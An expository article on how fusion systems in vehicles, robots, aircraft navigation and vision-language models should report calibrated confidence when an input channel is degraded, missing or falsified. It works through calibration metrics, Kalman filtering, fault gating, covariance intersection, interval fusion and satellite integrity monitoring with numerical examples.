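# Calibrated uncertainty when one input channel is degraded or missing

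## Fusion, calibration and the ways an input can fail

Many machines draw one conclusion from several inputs. A self-driving car may combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. An airliner combines satellite signals with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, takes an image and text. These systems usually attach a level of confidence to their conclusions, and a person or another program then acts on it. Engineers, statisticians and, more recently, machine-learning researchers have asked how that confidence should change when an input becomes noisy, goes missing or is false.

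A car is driving west shortly before sunset, and glare turns most of its forward camera's image white. The radar still gets an echo from about sixty metres ahead, but it picks up too little detail to tell a stopped van from, say, a steel plate in the road. The car has to estimate the probability that a vehicle is standing in its lane and decide how much doubt to report to the driver. The same problem has arisen in real crashes, including nine involving Tesla's camera-only system. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reviews those nine and describes how the system missed glare and similar conditions or warned of them only just before impact.

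### Channels and fusion

A channel is one stream of input to a system, such as the forward camera, a radar, a satellite signal, or the picture that comes with a question. Machine-learning papers mostly refer to modalities, which are kinds of input such as image, text, sound or range. Eight cameras on a car are eight channels but one modality, though the difference does not matter in most of the literature.

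Fusion means combining several channels into one estimate or answer. Vehicles need it because every sensor has its own weakness. The review *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) lists them: cameras perform poorly in low light, bad weather hampers lidar, and radar is too coarse to recognize objects in detail. Sensors can also be accurate in different directions. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a radar is good at measuring how far ahead an object is, and a camera at measuring how far it is to the side. The textbook describes fusion in terms of probability, where each reading is uncertain evidence about the true state of the world and the readings together give a narrower distribution than any one of them alone. This benefit depends on each sensor's real error matching the error assumed for it, and in the glare the camera's error is far larger than its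 designers assumed.

Neural networks can combine channels at different depths. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early fusion as joining raw inputs or low-level features before any joint processing. Mid-level fusion, the most common choice in recent designs, runs each channel through its own network and merges the resulting features. Late fusion keeps the channels separate until near the output and often combines finished predictions. The choice affects what engineers can learn about a failure. If camera and radar each produce a prediction, an engineer can see when the two disagree. Early fusion mixes the channels into shared features, so the single number it outputs shows neither the disagreement nor which channel the result depends on.

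Good fusion can make a failure harder to find. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that methods which compensate for a bad sensor do not, by themselves, identify which sensor is bad or what is wrong with it. A car with a failing lidar may still drive acceptably even though it has lost its safety margin.

### Degraded, missing and adversarial channels

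A degraded channel delivers data with more error than usual, a missing channel delivers nothing, and an adversarial channel delivers data that someone has falsified.

For setting confidence, the important difference between these failures is how easily the system can detect them. Absence is usually easy to detect because no data arrive, and software can keep a presence mask, a row of ones and zeros recording which channels are present for a given input. A camera that keeps resending its last frame is an exception, because it supplies no current information but is still marked as present. Degradation often goes unnoticed because the white image still arrives on time, in the right format and with the right number of pixels. Falsification is even harder to detect, since a capable attacker chooses content that will pass for genuine.

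Possenti and colleagues take their terms from ISO 26262, the safety standard for malfunctioning vehicle electronics. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail; an error is a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the correct one; a failure is the end of the intended behaviour. A cracked lens is a fault, the smeared image it produces is an error, and a system that stops detecting pedestrians has failed. Glare fits this scheme badly because nothing in the camera is abnormal. It falls under another standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards from equipment that works as designed but is inadequate for the conditions. The distinction matters in practice because a self-test that looks for broken parts will pass a working camera pointed at the sun.

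A second channel does not necessarily compensate when the first is degraded. Zhou and colleagues ran five camera-radar fusion networks on recorded driving data and manipulated one channel at a time, with eight kinds of attack on the camera and three on the radar. Even moderate camera attacks severely degraded both object detection and distance estimation. The radar attacks did much less damage, which they attribute to the networks' heavy dependence on camera features and to the filtering the networks apply to radar points. The attacks aimed only to reduce performance, and none tried to make the networks detect a particular object that was not there, so the experiment covers the milder end of what an adversary might do. Several of the attacks were ordinary blurs like those a dusty lens produces, so it may be impossible to tell from the data alone whether a blurred image is the result of dirt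 or an attack.

### Measuring whether confidence is right

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with the frequency of being right. (Sensor engineers also use the word for the alignment of an instrument, which is a different matter.) Formally, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates calibration with 100 predictions, each made at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The paper motivates this requirement with a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network has low confidence. That rule works only if the network's confidence drops when its camera input is degraded.

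No finite test can check the equation at every value of p. Evaluators therefore sort answers into groups of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, n is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a system gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first group and 0 in the second, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

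Error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two correct answers have confidences 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

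A confidence signal can look well calibrated by ECE and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports on a small model that identified 99% of clean food photographs correctly. Two confidence signals looked equally well calibrated on those photographs, but the probability the model assigned to its own output had an AUROC of 0.92, while the confidence it stated in words had an AUROC of 0.49. These two AUROC figures are unreliable because, with about a hundred photographs, 99% accuracy means only one wrong answer. The problem with ECE remains regardless of those figures, since a model that is nearly always right can look calibrated by reporting the same high confidence every time.

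Some systems report a range or a set of answers instead of a single answer. Coverage is how often the range or set contains the truth. If a car produces 200 distance intervals with a target coverage of 90%, and 176 of them contain the true distance, coverage is 88%. A system can achieve high coverage just by making its intervals very wide, so their width matters as well.

The uncertainty behind all these numbers has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and remains however much a model learns. Rain scatters laser pulses, for example, and no training can recover the lost echoes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, so it shrinks with more training. A detector trained without images of snow-covered cars would improve if it were given some. A missing channel, such as a camera that has been switched off, doesn't fit neatly into either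 category. It resembles aleatoric uncertainty because more training data would not restore the channel, and epistemic uncertainty because switching the camera back on would remove the doubt. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) classifies it as epistemic.

Temperature scaling is a common remedy for poor calibration. It divides a network's raw output scores by a single number T, chosen on held-out data. T above 1 lowers confidence and T below 1 raises it, without changing any of the network's answers. In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling cut one image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. But the method assumes that the held-out data and the later inputs come from the same distribution, and a failing channel breaks that assumption.

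### Calibrated on average, wrong when the camera fails

Suppose a system always reports 90% confidence. In clear conditions, which account for nine tenths of its inputs, it is right 95% of the time. The other tenth have a degraded channel, and it is right on 45% of them. Over a thousand inputs, the counts are as follows.

| Condition | Inputs | Reported confidence | Correct answers | Confidence minus accuracy |
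|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 90% | 855 (95%) | −5 points |
| Degraded | 100 | 90% | 45 (45%) | +45 points |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 (90%) | 0 |

All the answers fall into one confidence group, which is 90% accurate, and ECE is exactly zero. Yet the system is overconfident by 45 points when a channel fails, and those inputs, a tenth of the total, account for 55 of its 100 mistakes. A rule such as "hand control to the driver below 60% confidence" would never take effect.

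A second system gives the same answers but reports 95% confidence in clear conditions and 45% in degraded ones. Its ECE is also zero. AUROC distinguishes the two systems, at 0.50 for the constant one and 0.75 for the one whose confidence varies, but it doesn't show that the camera is the reason. The first system's zero ECE also depends on the mix of conditions. In a foggy month when half the inputs are degraded, its accuracy drops to 70% and its ECE rises to 20 points, although the system hasn't changed. Temperature scaling doesn't help here. If the task has two possible answers, the best single temperature for the original mix is T = 1, which leaves the confidences unchanged.

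Measured systems show the same pattern. In Ferdous's test, severe low light cut the model's accuracy from 99% to 22%, close to guessing among four options, while its stated confidence stayed near 87%. A temperature of 0.5, chosen on clean images, reduced ECE on those images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756. The model had been slightly underconfident on clean images, so this temperature increased its confidence, which worsened its overconfidence in low light.

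Overall coverage can hide the problem too. Moayedikia paired images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken ones and built sets of possible digits with a coverage target of 90%. With one threshold for all inputs, coverage was 89% when both channels were present and 67% when one was missing. The error went the other way on a benchmark of sentiment in video clips, where a single threshold gave 88% coverage when all channels were present and 94% when any were missing, so the system was too cautious about incomplete inputs.

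This cancelling of errors also occurs in language models. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) tested twelve of them on four benchmarks and found many cases where overconfidence on one kind of input offset underconfidence on another. For some combinations of model and benchmark, the errors were mostly uniform.

A stricter requirement, multicalibration, is that confidence match outcomes within many subgroups as well as overall. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proved that a predictor can meet it, to a chosen tolerance, for any collection of large subgroups with little added complexity. The restriction to large subgroups matters when failures are rare. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) scores the error by averaging the gap between outcome and confidence over all inputs, counting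 the gap as zero for inputs outside the subgroup. For the degraded inputs above, that gives 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. If the camera failed on one input in a thousand, the same 45-point error would score only 0.00045. Calibration therefore has to be measured separately for each state of the channels, averaging only over inputs in that state. The presence mask identifies the groups with missing channels, but the system in use has no label for degraded ones, so a tester has to create those groups by degrading inputs on purpose.

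### Five views and four disagreements

In estimation theory, uncertainty is calculated from an explicit model of each sensor's errors, so it automatically increases when a sensor is lost. Fault-tolerant navigation methods allow for false inputs and bound the position error they could cause. In deep learning, a network learns from examples how much weight to give each channel. Some statistical methods replace the single probability with either a measure of how much evidence is lacking or a set of answers with known coverage. Language model researchers ask the model how sure it is or compute a confidence from its output probabilities.

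These approaches differ on whether confidence must fall whenever an input drops out, since losing a misleading channel may help. They also differ on whether to replace the missing input with a guess and continue. A third dispute is whether a system can detect that its own input has degraded, and in the glare case everything else depends on this. The last is about what to tell the person in the driver's seat and how much uncertainty should make the machine stop.

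## Computing the uncertainty from a model of each sensor

Estimation theorists rely on Bayes' rule. If a car's designers know the size and shape of every sensor's error, the rule gives the right confidence for any combination of sensors, and nobody has to prepare the system separately for the case where one is missing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* writes the rule as

p(x | z₁, …, zₘ) ∝ p(x) × p(z₁ | x) × … × p(zₘ | x)

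Here x is the unknown quantity, p(x) is its probability before any reading arrives, and each remaining factor is the probability of getting the reading zᵢ if x were the true value. A sensor that delivers no reading contributes no factor.

The rule requires the sensors' errors to be independent of each other once x is fixed. Dropping a missing sensor's factor is also correct only if whether the reading is missing does not depend on x. For example, if a lidar gets no echo because the road ahead is empty, the missing echo is some evidence about the road.

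### Weighting by inverse variance

Suppose a car measures the distance to a van with a camera and a lidar. The camera's error has a standard deviation of 2 m and the lidar's 0.5 m, and both errors are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with an average of zero. With no earlier information about the distance, Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average in which each sensor's weight is proportional to one over its variance, the square of its standard deviation. The inverse variances add:

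1/σ² = 1/2² + 1/0.5² = 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, so σ = 0.49 m

The lidar gets 94% of the weight and the camera 6%. If the camera reads 62 m and the lidar 60 m, the fused estimate is 60.1 m. If the lidar drops out, only the camera's 0.25 remains in the sum and the error rises to 2 m. Losing the camera instead raises the error to 0.5 m, barely more than with both sensors. Every independent sensor adds a positive amount to the sum, so in this model the reported error always rises when one drops out.

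That sum does not include the readings, so the formula gives 0.49 m whether the camera and lidar agree to within ten centimetres or differ by ten metres.

### The Kalman filter

A moving car needs a new estimate many times a second, and earlier readings still carry some information about the present. The Kalman filter handles this by alternating two steps. It keeps an estimate x and a covariance matrix P, which holds the variance of each estimated quantity and the correlations between their errors. The prediction step moves both forward in time:

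x̄ = A x + B u

P̄ = A P Aᵀ + Q

A describes how the quantities evolve, B u is the effect of known control inputs such as braking, and Q is the variance of everything the motion model leaves out. When a reading z arrives, the update step corrects the prediction:

S = C P̄ Cᵀ + R

K = P̄ Cᵀ S⁻¹

x = x̄ + K (z − C x̄)

P = (I − K C) P̄

C converts the estimated quantities into what the sensor would read, R is the sensor's error covariance, and I is the identity matrix. The gain K determines how far the reading moves the estimate. A noisy sensor has a large R and therefore a small gain. When a reading is missing, the filter skips the update step, so P keeps the Q that the prediction step added.

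Suppose the distance to the van can change unpredictably by about 0.5 m between steps, which makes Q 0.25 m². If both sensors stop giving readings when the fused error is 0.49 m, the reported error grows to 1.1 m after four steps and 2.1 m after sixteen. If only the lidar stops, the camera's readings offset the growth and the error settles at 0.94 m, compared with 0.38 m when both sensors work. These two settled errors are lower than those from a single set of readings because the filter also uses earlier readings.

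While a sensor is missing, the uncertainty grows automatically at a rate that follows from the physics of the motion, and it shrinks again when the sensor returns. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* also gives an equivalent information form, which stores the inverse of P. In this form, fusing several sensors means adding one term, Cᵀ R⁻¹ C, for each sensor that returned a reading.

But z occurs only in the equation for x. The covariance depends on which sensors reported and on the numbers the designers entered for Q and R, and the content of the readings has no effect on it. (The extended Kalman filter, or EKF, which replaces curved relationships with straight-line approximations around the current estimate, lets the readings in only through the choice of where to approximate.)

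### Fog

Now let fog raise the lidar's real error to 4 m while R stays at its clear-weather value. The filter still gives the lidar 94% of the weight and still reports 0.49 m. The actual error is

√(0.94² × 4² + 0.06² × 2²) ≈ 3.8 m

which is nearly twice what the camera would achieve alone.

| Situation (single pair of readings) | Reported error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air, both sensors | 0.49 m | 0.49 m |
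| Lidar silent | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Fog, lidar error still set to 0.5 m | 0.49 m | 3.8 m |
| Fog, lidar error set to 4 m | 1.8 m | 1.8 m |

The last row shows why estimation theorists blame the sensor model rather than the fusion method. With the right value for the lidar, even a fogged reading brings the fused error slightly below the camera's 2 m.

The model can also include the fog. Suppose the lidar is fogged 10% of the time. Bayes' rule updates that probability according to how much the camera and lidar disagree, and the system averages over the fogged and clear cases. If the sensors agree exactly, the probability of fog falls to 5% and the reported error is 0.62 m. A disagreement of 3 m leaves the probability almost unchanged, at 11%, but raises the reported error to 1.0 m. A disagreement of 6 m raises the probability to 59% and the reported error to 2.6 m. A Bayesian system can therefore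 lower its confidence in response to its sensor readings, provided that its designers listed the failure in advance and knew roughly how common and how severe it was.

Most working filters have no such list. They have one R per sensor and some checks around it.

### Testing a reading against the prediction

The most common check uses the innovation, the difference between a reading and its predicted value. If the model is right, the innovation has covariance S, and its normalized square

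NIS = (z − C x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − C x̄)

follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard Gaussian variables. A gate discards any reading whose NIS is improbably large. For the camera and lidar, let the camera supply the prediction. The disagreement then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.06 m, and a gate that keeps 95% of healthy lidar readings discards those more than 4.04 m away from the camera's.

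Drone autopilots rely on such gates. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, compares each new satellite position with one predicted from the inertial sensors, which radio interference does not corrupt in the same way. Its manual page *EKF Failsafe* shows the log of a flight in which interference, probably from a radio tower, corrupted the satellite positions. The drone switched to landing soon after the innovations for both position and velocity rose above the threshold of 0.8.

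A gate catches large errors far better than moderate ones. Suppose a fault makes the lidar read 3 m too far. About 69% of its readings still pass the 4.04 m gate, and those that pass move the estimate by 2.8 m on average, while the reported error stays at 0.49 m. The gate has to be wide enough to allow for the error of the camera, which is less accurate than the lidar, and this limits how well the camera can be used to check the lidar.

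Averaging the disagreement over ten readings with independent errors reduces its standard deviation to 0.65 m, so a steady 3 m offset stands out clearly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* accordingly recommends a moving average of the NIS for each sensor. In a running filter, though, the prediction already incorporates earlier lidar readings, so it drifts towards the faulty sensor and the innovations shrink. The comparison therefore works best against an estimate that excludes the suspect sensor.

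When its processor has the capacity, the open-source autopilot PX4 runs several filters side by side on different combinations of sensors and selects the one whose data are most consistent. According to its manual, a single filter with sensors selected beforehand protects against loss of data, but not against a sensor too inaccurate for the filter and flight controller to compensate for. Aviation standards are stricter and require a protection level, which bounds the position error even when the tests have missed a fault.

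### Comparing errors with the reported covariance

If a filter's designers have access to the true state, they can test its confidence directly. The normalized estimation error squared, or NEES, divides the squared error by the reported covariance:

NEES = eᵀ P⁻¹ e

where e is the difference between the true state and the estimate. When the covariance is right, the average NEES equals the number of estimated quantities. Larger values mean overconfidence and smaller ones excessive caution. For the single distance in the example the average should be 1, and in the fog it is about 60.

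*Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains that NEES is available only in simulation or with an external reference system, while NIS needs only the measurements. However, NIS is much less sensitive. In the fog the average NIS is 4.7, because the camera's large expected error is in the denominator and hides much of the lidar's error.

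*You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026) used reference tracks to test four filters that estimate a vehicle's path from lidar scans and inertial sensors. Over 67 recorded tracks, the reported covariances were too small by factors of between a hundred and ten million, or very roughly ten to three thousand in standard deviation. On the easier dataset, the reported uncertainties were millimetres, but the errors were centimetres. On the harder one, each filter diverged on at least 21 of the 55 tracks. In the worst case, in an urban tunnel, the reported uncertainty was centimetres and the error was kilometres.

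Rønning and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the update step, where the filters count each lidar measurement as more new information than it contains. The covariances were already far too small after one update, which the slow shrinkage from repeated straight-line approximation would not explain. An error common to all the points of a scan, such as a misaligned sensor, accounted for only a small part of the gap. When they varied the settings on fixed tracks, the covariance depended almost entirely on the settings and little on the size of the residual errors. A navigation system that relies on such a covariance therefore cannot use it to detect that the vehicle is lost.

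For vehicles without a reference track, they propose comparing two filters. If the estimates differ by more than their combined covariances allow, and the filters' errors aren't negatively correlated, at least one filter is overconfident. Agreement doesn't rule out overconfidence, because an error both filters share cancels out of the difference.

*ModTrack* (2026), which tracks objects from several viewpoints, errs in the opposite direction, reporting position covariances slightly wider than the actual errors. Its test covered only cases where the system had matched a track to the right object, so it excluded mismatches, which may be the system's worst mistakes.

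Unmodelled errors often cause overconfidence. *Observability Analysis and Online Calibration of Visual-Inertial-Wheel Odometry for 4WIS4WID Mobile Robots* (2026) simulated a robot that estimates its position and orientation from a camera, inertial sensors and its wheels. The average NEES should have been 6. It was 3.56 when the filter also estimated the wheel dimensions and sensor positions during the drive, and 10.39 when it treated them as known, because the covariance then had no term for errors in them. In another configuration, five of 20 runs diverged, so the average was 170.75 although the median was only 2.03. A single average can therefore be misleading here too.

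Estimating such parameters along with the position is a general technique. For a lidar with an unknown offset b, the designers add b to the quantities the filter estimates and let it vary slowly. The filter then computes a variance for b, and a disagreement with the camera can change the estimate of b as well as the estimate of distance. This works only while some other sensor without the same offset is reporting.

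### Adjusting the noise while the system runs

A filter can raise a sensor's R instead of discarding its bad readings. In the fog, the disagreement between camera and lidar has a variance of 2² + 4² = 20 m². Subtracting the camera's known 4 m² leaves 16 m², so the lidar's real error is 4 m. Setting the lidar's R to 16 m² reduces the fused error from 3.8 m to 1.8 m.

*FusionCore* (2026), a filter for robots with inertial sensors, wheel encoders and satellite positioning, updates R in this spirit:

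R ← (1 − α) R + α Ĉ

Ĉ is the measured covariance of the last 50 innovations and α is 0.01. In one test the assumed satellite error started at 2.5 m and reached the true value of 0.8 m within 32 seconds. The rule doesn't subtract the prediction's own uncertainty, so it tends to overestimate the noise, which is safer than underestimating it. It also adapts slowly. With this α, R needs about 69 updates to move halfway to a new value, and during that time a sudden fog bank leaves the filter overconfident.

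A more serious difficulty is that the disagreement doesn't show which sensor has deteriorated. The variance would also be 20 m² if the lidar were fine and the camera's error had risen to 4.4 m. A filter that attributed the disagreement to the lidar would then give 80% of the weight to the bad camera and report an uncertainty of 1.8 m when the actual error was 3.6 m. Telling the two cases apart requires a third sensor or evidence from within the lidar data.

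Several recent robots use evidence of the second kind. Lidar positioning works by matching the shapes in successive scans, and it fails in places such as a long smooth tunnel, where every scan looks alike and the match can slide along the walls. Engineers call this degeneracy. *AIMS* (2026), a filter for a four-legged robot, computes a severity D from the lidar data and divides the lidar covariance by a reliability factor:

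R′ = R / exp(−ηD)

The constant η sets how strongly R responds to the severity D. Raising the error from 0.5 m to 4 m in the example requires a 64-fold increase in R, so ηD must be about 4.2. The formula doesn't guarantee the right error for a given severity, so someone has to fit η to data. *Degradation-Aware Cooperative Multi-Modal GNSS-Denied Localization Leveraging LiDAR-Based Robot Detections* (2025) instead uses a yes-or-no test, which counts lidar positioning as unreliable when the scan constrains the position too weakly in the least constrained direction.

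The benefit of a better covariance depends on the surroundings. *Degeneracy-Resilient Teach and Repeat for Geometrically Challenging Environments Using FMCW Lidar* (2026) compared an estimated covariance for the robot's own motion with five fixed ones, scaled from a hundredth to a hundred times a base value. In an environment without features, the estimated covariance gave a smaller sideways error than all five. In environments with features to match, the choice of covariance made less difference because frequent position fixes corrected the position estimate. *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization* (2025) used a neural network to predict the covariance of each scan. On recorded drives, the predicted covariance generally performed as well as or better than a fixed value.

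*When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to the fog example, in which a ground robot drove through tunnels filled with artificial smoke. The robot computed one position estimate from lidar and another from radar, each combined with inertial sensors. A neural network trained only on clear-air data monitored twelve features of the lidar stream, including the number of echoes, their brightness and the distance between the two position estimates. When the features departed far enough from the clear-air pattern, the robot switched to radar. In one smoke-filled tunnel it switched after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the lidar stopped delivering scans. By the end, the lidar-based position had diverged so far that its root-mean-square distance from the position the robot used was about 18 km.

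The network runs only when a new lidar scan arrives, so it can't detect when the scans stop. Mukherjee and colleagues added a separate rule that switches to radar whenever the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old.

The tunnels had no independent record of the robot's true position, so the experiment shows that the robot followed the radar estimate to within about 1.1 m, but not how accurate that estimate was. Detection may also be slow, because the network examines 100 scans at a time, at about five scans a second, and the robot averages the result over another 50. When the researchers removed the features describing how echoes were distributed in space, the switch came at 125 seconds, only five seconds before the lidar stopped producing data. The method also selects a position without computing a new covariance for it, so a planner that uses the position would still need an error figure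 from another source.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculations so far assume that the sensors err independently. If the camera and lidar both depend on the same slightly wrong map, their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard formula still gives an error of 0.49 m, but the actual error is 0.54 m. Using the lidar alone would be more accurate, with an error of 0.5 m.

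The effect is small here because one sensor dominates, but it is much larger when many similar estimates are combined. In an extreme case, a frozen camera sends the same frame 100 times. For a stationary scene, a filter that treated the copies as independent would report an error of 2/√100 = 0.2 m, although the error is still 2 m. The same problem can occur in networks of vehicles even when nothing is faulty. If car A sends its estimate to car B, and B includes it in its own estimate and sends the result back, A then counts its own reading as new evidence.

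A filter can correct for a correlation of known size, but in a network it is usually impossible to keep track of who learned what from whom. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection for this situation in 1997. It combines two estimates x₁ and x₂, with covariances P₁ and P₂, as follows:

P⁻¹ = ω P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹

x = P (ω P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹ x₂)

The system chooses ω between 0 and 1 to make P as small as possible, usually measured by its trace (the sum of the variances) or its determinant. The formula differs from ordinary fusion only in the two weights, which add up to one, so the method never counts more than one estimate's worth of evidence. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, explain that if neither input's covariance understates its error, the fused covariance doesn't either, however the two errors are correlated.

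The drawback of covariance intersection is a wider estimate. For a single quantity, it uses only the more accurate sensor's estimate. In the example it gives the lidar's 0.5 m, which loses little, but for two independent sensors with errors of 2 m each it gives 2 m, where ordinary fusion gives 1.4 m. The method gains more when the sensors are accurate in different directions. Suppose one has an error of 2 m forwards and 0.5 m sideways, and the other the reverse. If their errors are independent, ordinary fusion gives an error of 0.49 m in both directions and covariance intersection gives 0.69 m. That is twice the variance, as Forsling and colleagues find for perpendicular errors of this kind, but still far below the 2 m error in each sensor's weak direction.

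Some of this looseness is unavoidable. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method gives a tighter bound for two estimates when their correlation is completely unknown. A tighter bound may exist for three or more estimates.

The guarantee holds only if no input understates its error, and the fogged lidar does understate its error. When the lidar's stated error is 0.5 m, covariance intersection ignores the camera and gives an estimate with a stated error of 0.5 m and an actual error of 4 m. Ordinary fusion would have done slightly better, with an actual error of 3.8 m.

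## Bounding the error when some inputs may be false

Covariance intersection failed on the fogged lidar because it relied on the lidar's stated error of 0.5 m. Engineers who certify aircraft navigation instead assume that up to f of the n channels may be wrong by any amount, and they report an error bound that still holds. They call this property integrity, to distinguish it from accuracy. The bound does not depend on why a reading is wrong, so it covers broken sensors, fogged sensors and falsified readings.

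### Fusing intervals

In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) represents each sensor by an interval instead of a single number. An engineer derives the interval from the sensor's specification. If a thermometer is accurate to half a degree, and the temperature cannot change faster than 0.1 degrees a second, the interval starts one degree wide and grows by 0.1 degrees on each side every second after the reading. The sensor is correct if its interval contains the true value and is no wider than the specification allows.

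If at most f of the n sensors are wrong, the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals. The fusion method follows directly:

1. Sort the endpoints of all the intervals.
2. Go through them in order, adding one to a count where an interval starts and subtracting one where it ends.
3. Find the lowest and highest points that lie in at least n − f intervals.
4. Report everything between those two points.

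Suppose three sensors measure a distance in metres and return the intervals [8, 12], [11, 13] and [14, 15], and at most one of them is wrong. The true distance must then lie in at least two of the intervals. Only the points from 11 to 12 do, so the fused interval is [11, 12]. The third sensor's interval does not overlap it, so that sensor must be faulty.

Suppose the third sensor stops reporting and the engineer still allows for one fault among the other two. A point then needs to lie in only one interval, so the answer widens from 1 m to 5 m, covering [8, 13]. This happens even though the lost sensor was wrong. While it was reporting, its visible error accounted for the one permitted fault, so the other two had to be right, but without its reading either of them could be false.

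The interval widens only if the engineer assumes that another fault is still possible. Marzullo lets the engineer reduce both n and f by one for each failure detected. If the silence counts as the one permitted fault, the remaining two sensors must both be right and the answer stays at [11, 12]. The readings are the same in both cases, so the engineer has to choose based on knowledge of how the sensors fail.

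Marzullo proved that with at least 2f + 1 sensors, the fused interval is never wider than the (2f + 1)th narrowest input. With fewer, it can be wider than every input, as [8, 13] is. Tolerating one fault takes two sensors if every failure is detectable, three if a faulty interval can be anywhere but is never too wide, and four if it can also have any width.

A small change in one input can change the method's answer abruptly. If the second sensor's interval extends to 13.9 m instead of 13 m, the answer is still [11, 12]. If it extends to 14 m, it touches the third interval, so the point 14 lies in two intervals and the answer jumps to [11, 14], although no value between 12 and 14 is possible. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used a computer proof system to confirm that Marzullo's interval always contains the true value, but he preferred a rule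 by Schmid and Schossmaier that changes smoothly. For one fault, their rule takes the second-highest lower end and the second-lowest upper end, which gives [11, 13.9] in the first case and [11, 14] in the second.

### Integrity monitoring in aircraft

A satellite receiver measures its distance to each satellite in view and solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Four satellites are therefore enough for a position, but four measurements always fit four unknowns exactly, however wrong they are. A fifth measurement can disagree with the rest. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) looks for such disagreement in the residuals

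r = z − G x̂

where z holds the measured distances, x̂ is the best-fitting position and clock error, and G converts x̂ into the distances it implies. The receiver raises an alert when the sum of the squared residuals passes a threshold. The test resembles a Kalman filter's chi-square gate, but it compares measurements from a single moment, so earlier faulty readings cannot distort it.

A fault can also be small enough to pass. RAIM therefore needs a second calculation, which finds the largest position error that an undetected fault could cause. This is the protection level:

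protection level = (largest slope) × d + margin for ordinary noise

A satellite's slope is the position error that its fault causes for each metre of residual. The residual d is the largest that a fault can produce while still having more than a set chance of going undetected. Both depend on the satellites' positions and the noise in their signals, so the receiver can calculate the protection level from them without knowing whether a fault exists.

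In the camera and lidar example from the Kalman filter section, the residual is the disagreement between the two sensors, and the gate allows 4.04 m. A lidar fault of 10.4 m has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, because ordinary noise would have to cancel 6.4 m of it. The lidar has 94% of the weight, so its slope is 0.94 and the fault moves the estimate by 9.8 m. Ordinary noise has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of adding another 1.5 m, which brings the protection level to 11.3 m, compared with the 0.49 m error the filter reported for the same pair of readings.

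That gate raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy readings, far too many for an aircraft. Cutting false alarms to one in 100,000 requires a wider gate, which raises the protection level to 16 m. Giving the camera and lidar equal weights would double the ordinary error to 1.0 m but, with the original gate, would lower the protection level to about 8 m. The most accurate weighting is therefore less safe, because it relies so heavily on one sensor.

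The system compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error that the manoeuvre can tolerate. If the protection level is higher, the aircraft is not allowed to use the position for that manoeuvre, even if the actual error is tiny. Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* defines a third quantity, the time to alert, as the longest permitted time between the error exceeding the protection level and the alarm reaching the user.

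Aviation authorities set these limits separately for each type of operation. *Amendment to Philippine Civil Aviation Regulations* (Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines, 2023) reproduces the international figures. For a Category I precision approach, in which instruments guide the aircraft down to about 60 m above the runway, the alert limit is 40 m horizontally and between 10 and 35 m vertically, and the time to alert is six seconds. The international standard allows a risk of two in ten million per approach that the error exceeds the limit without a timely alert. A non-precision approach, which has no vertical guidance, has a horizontal limit of 556 m and a time to alert of ten seconds.

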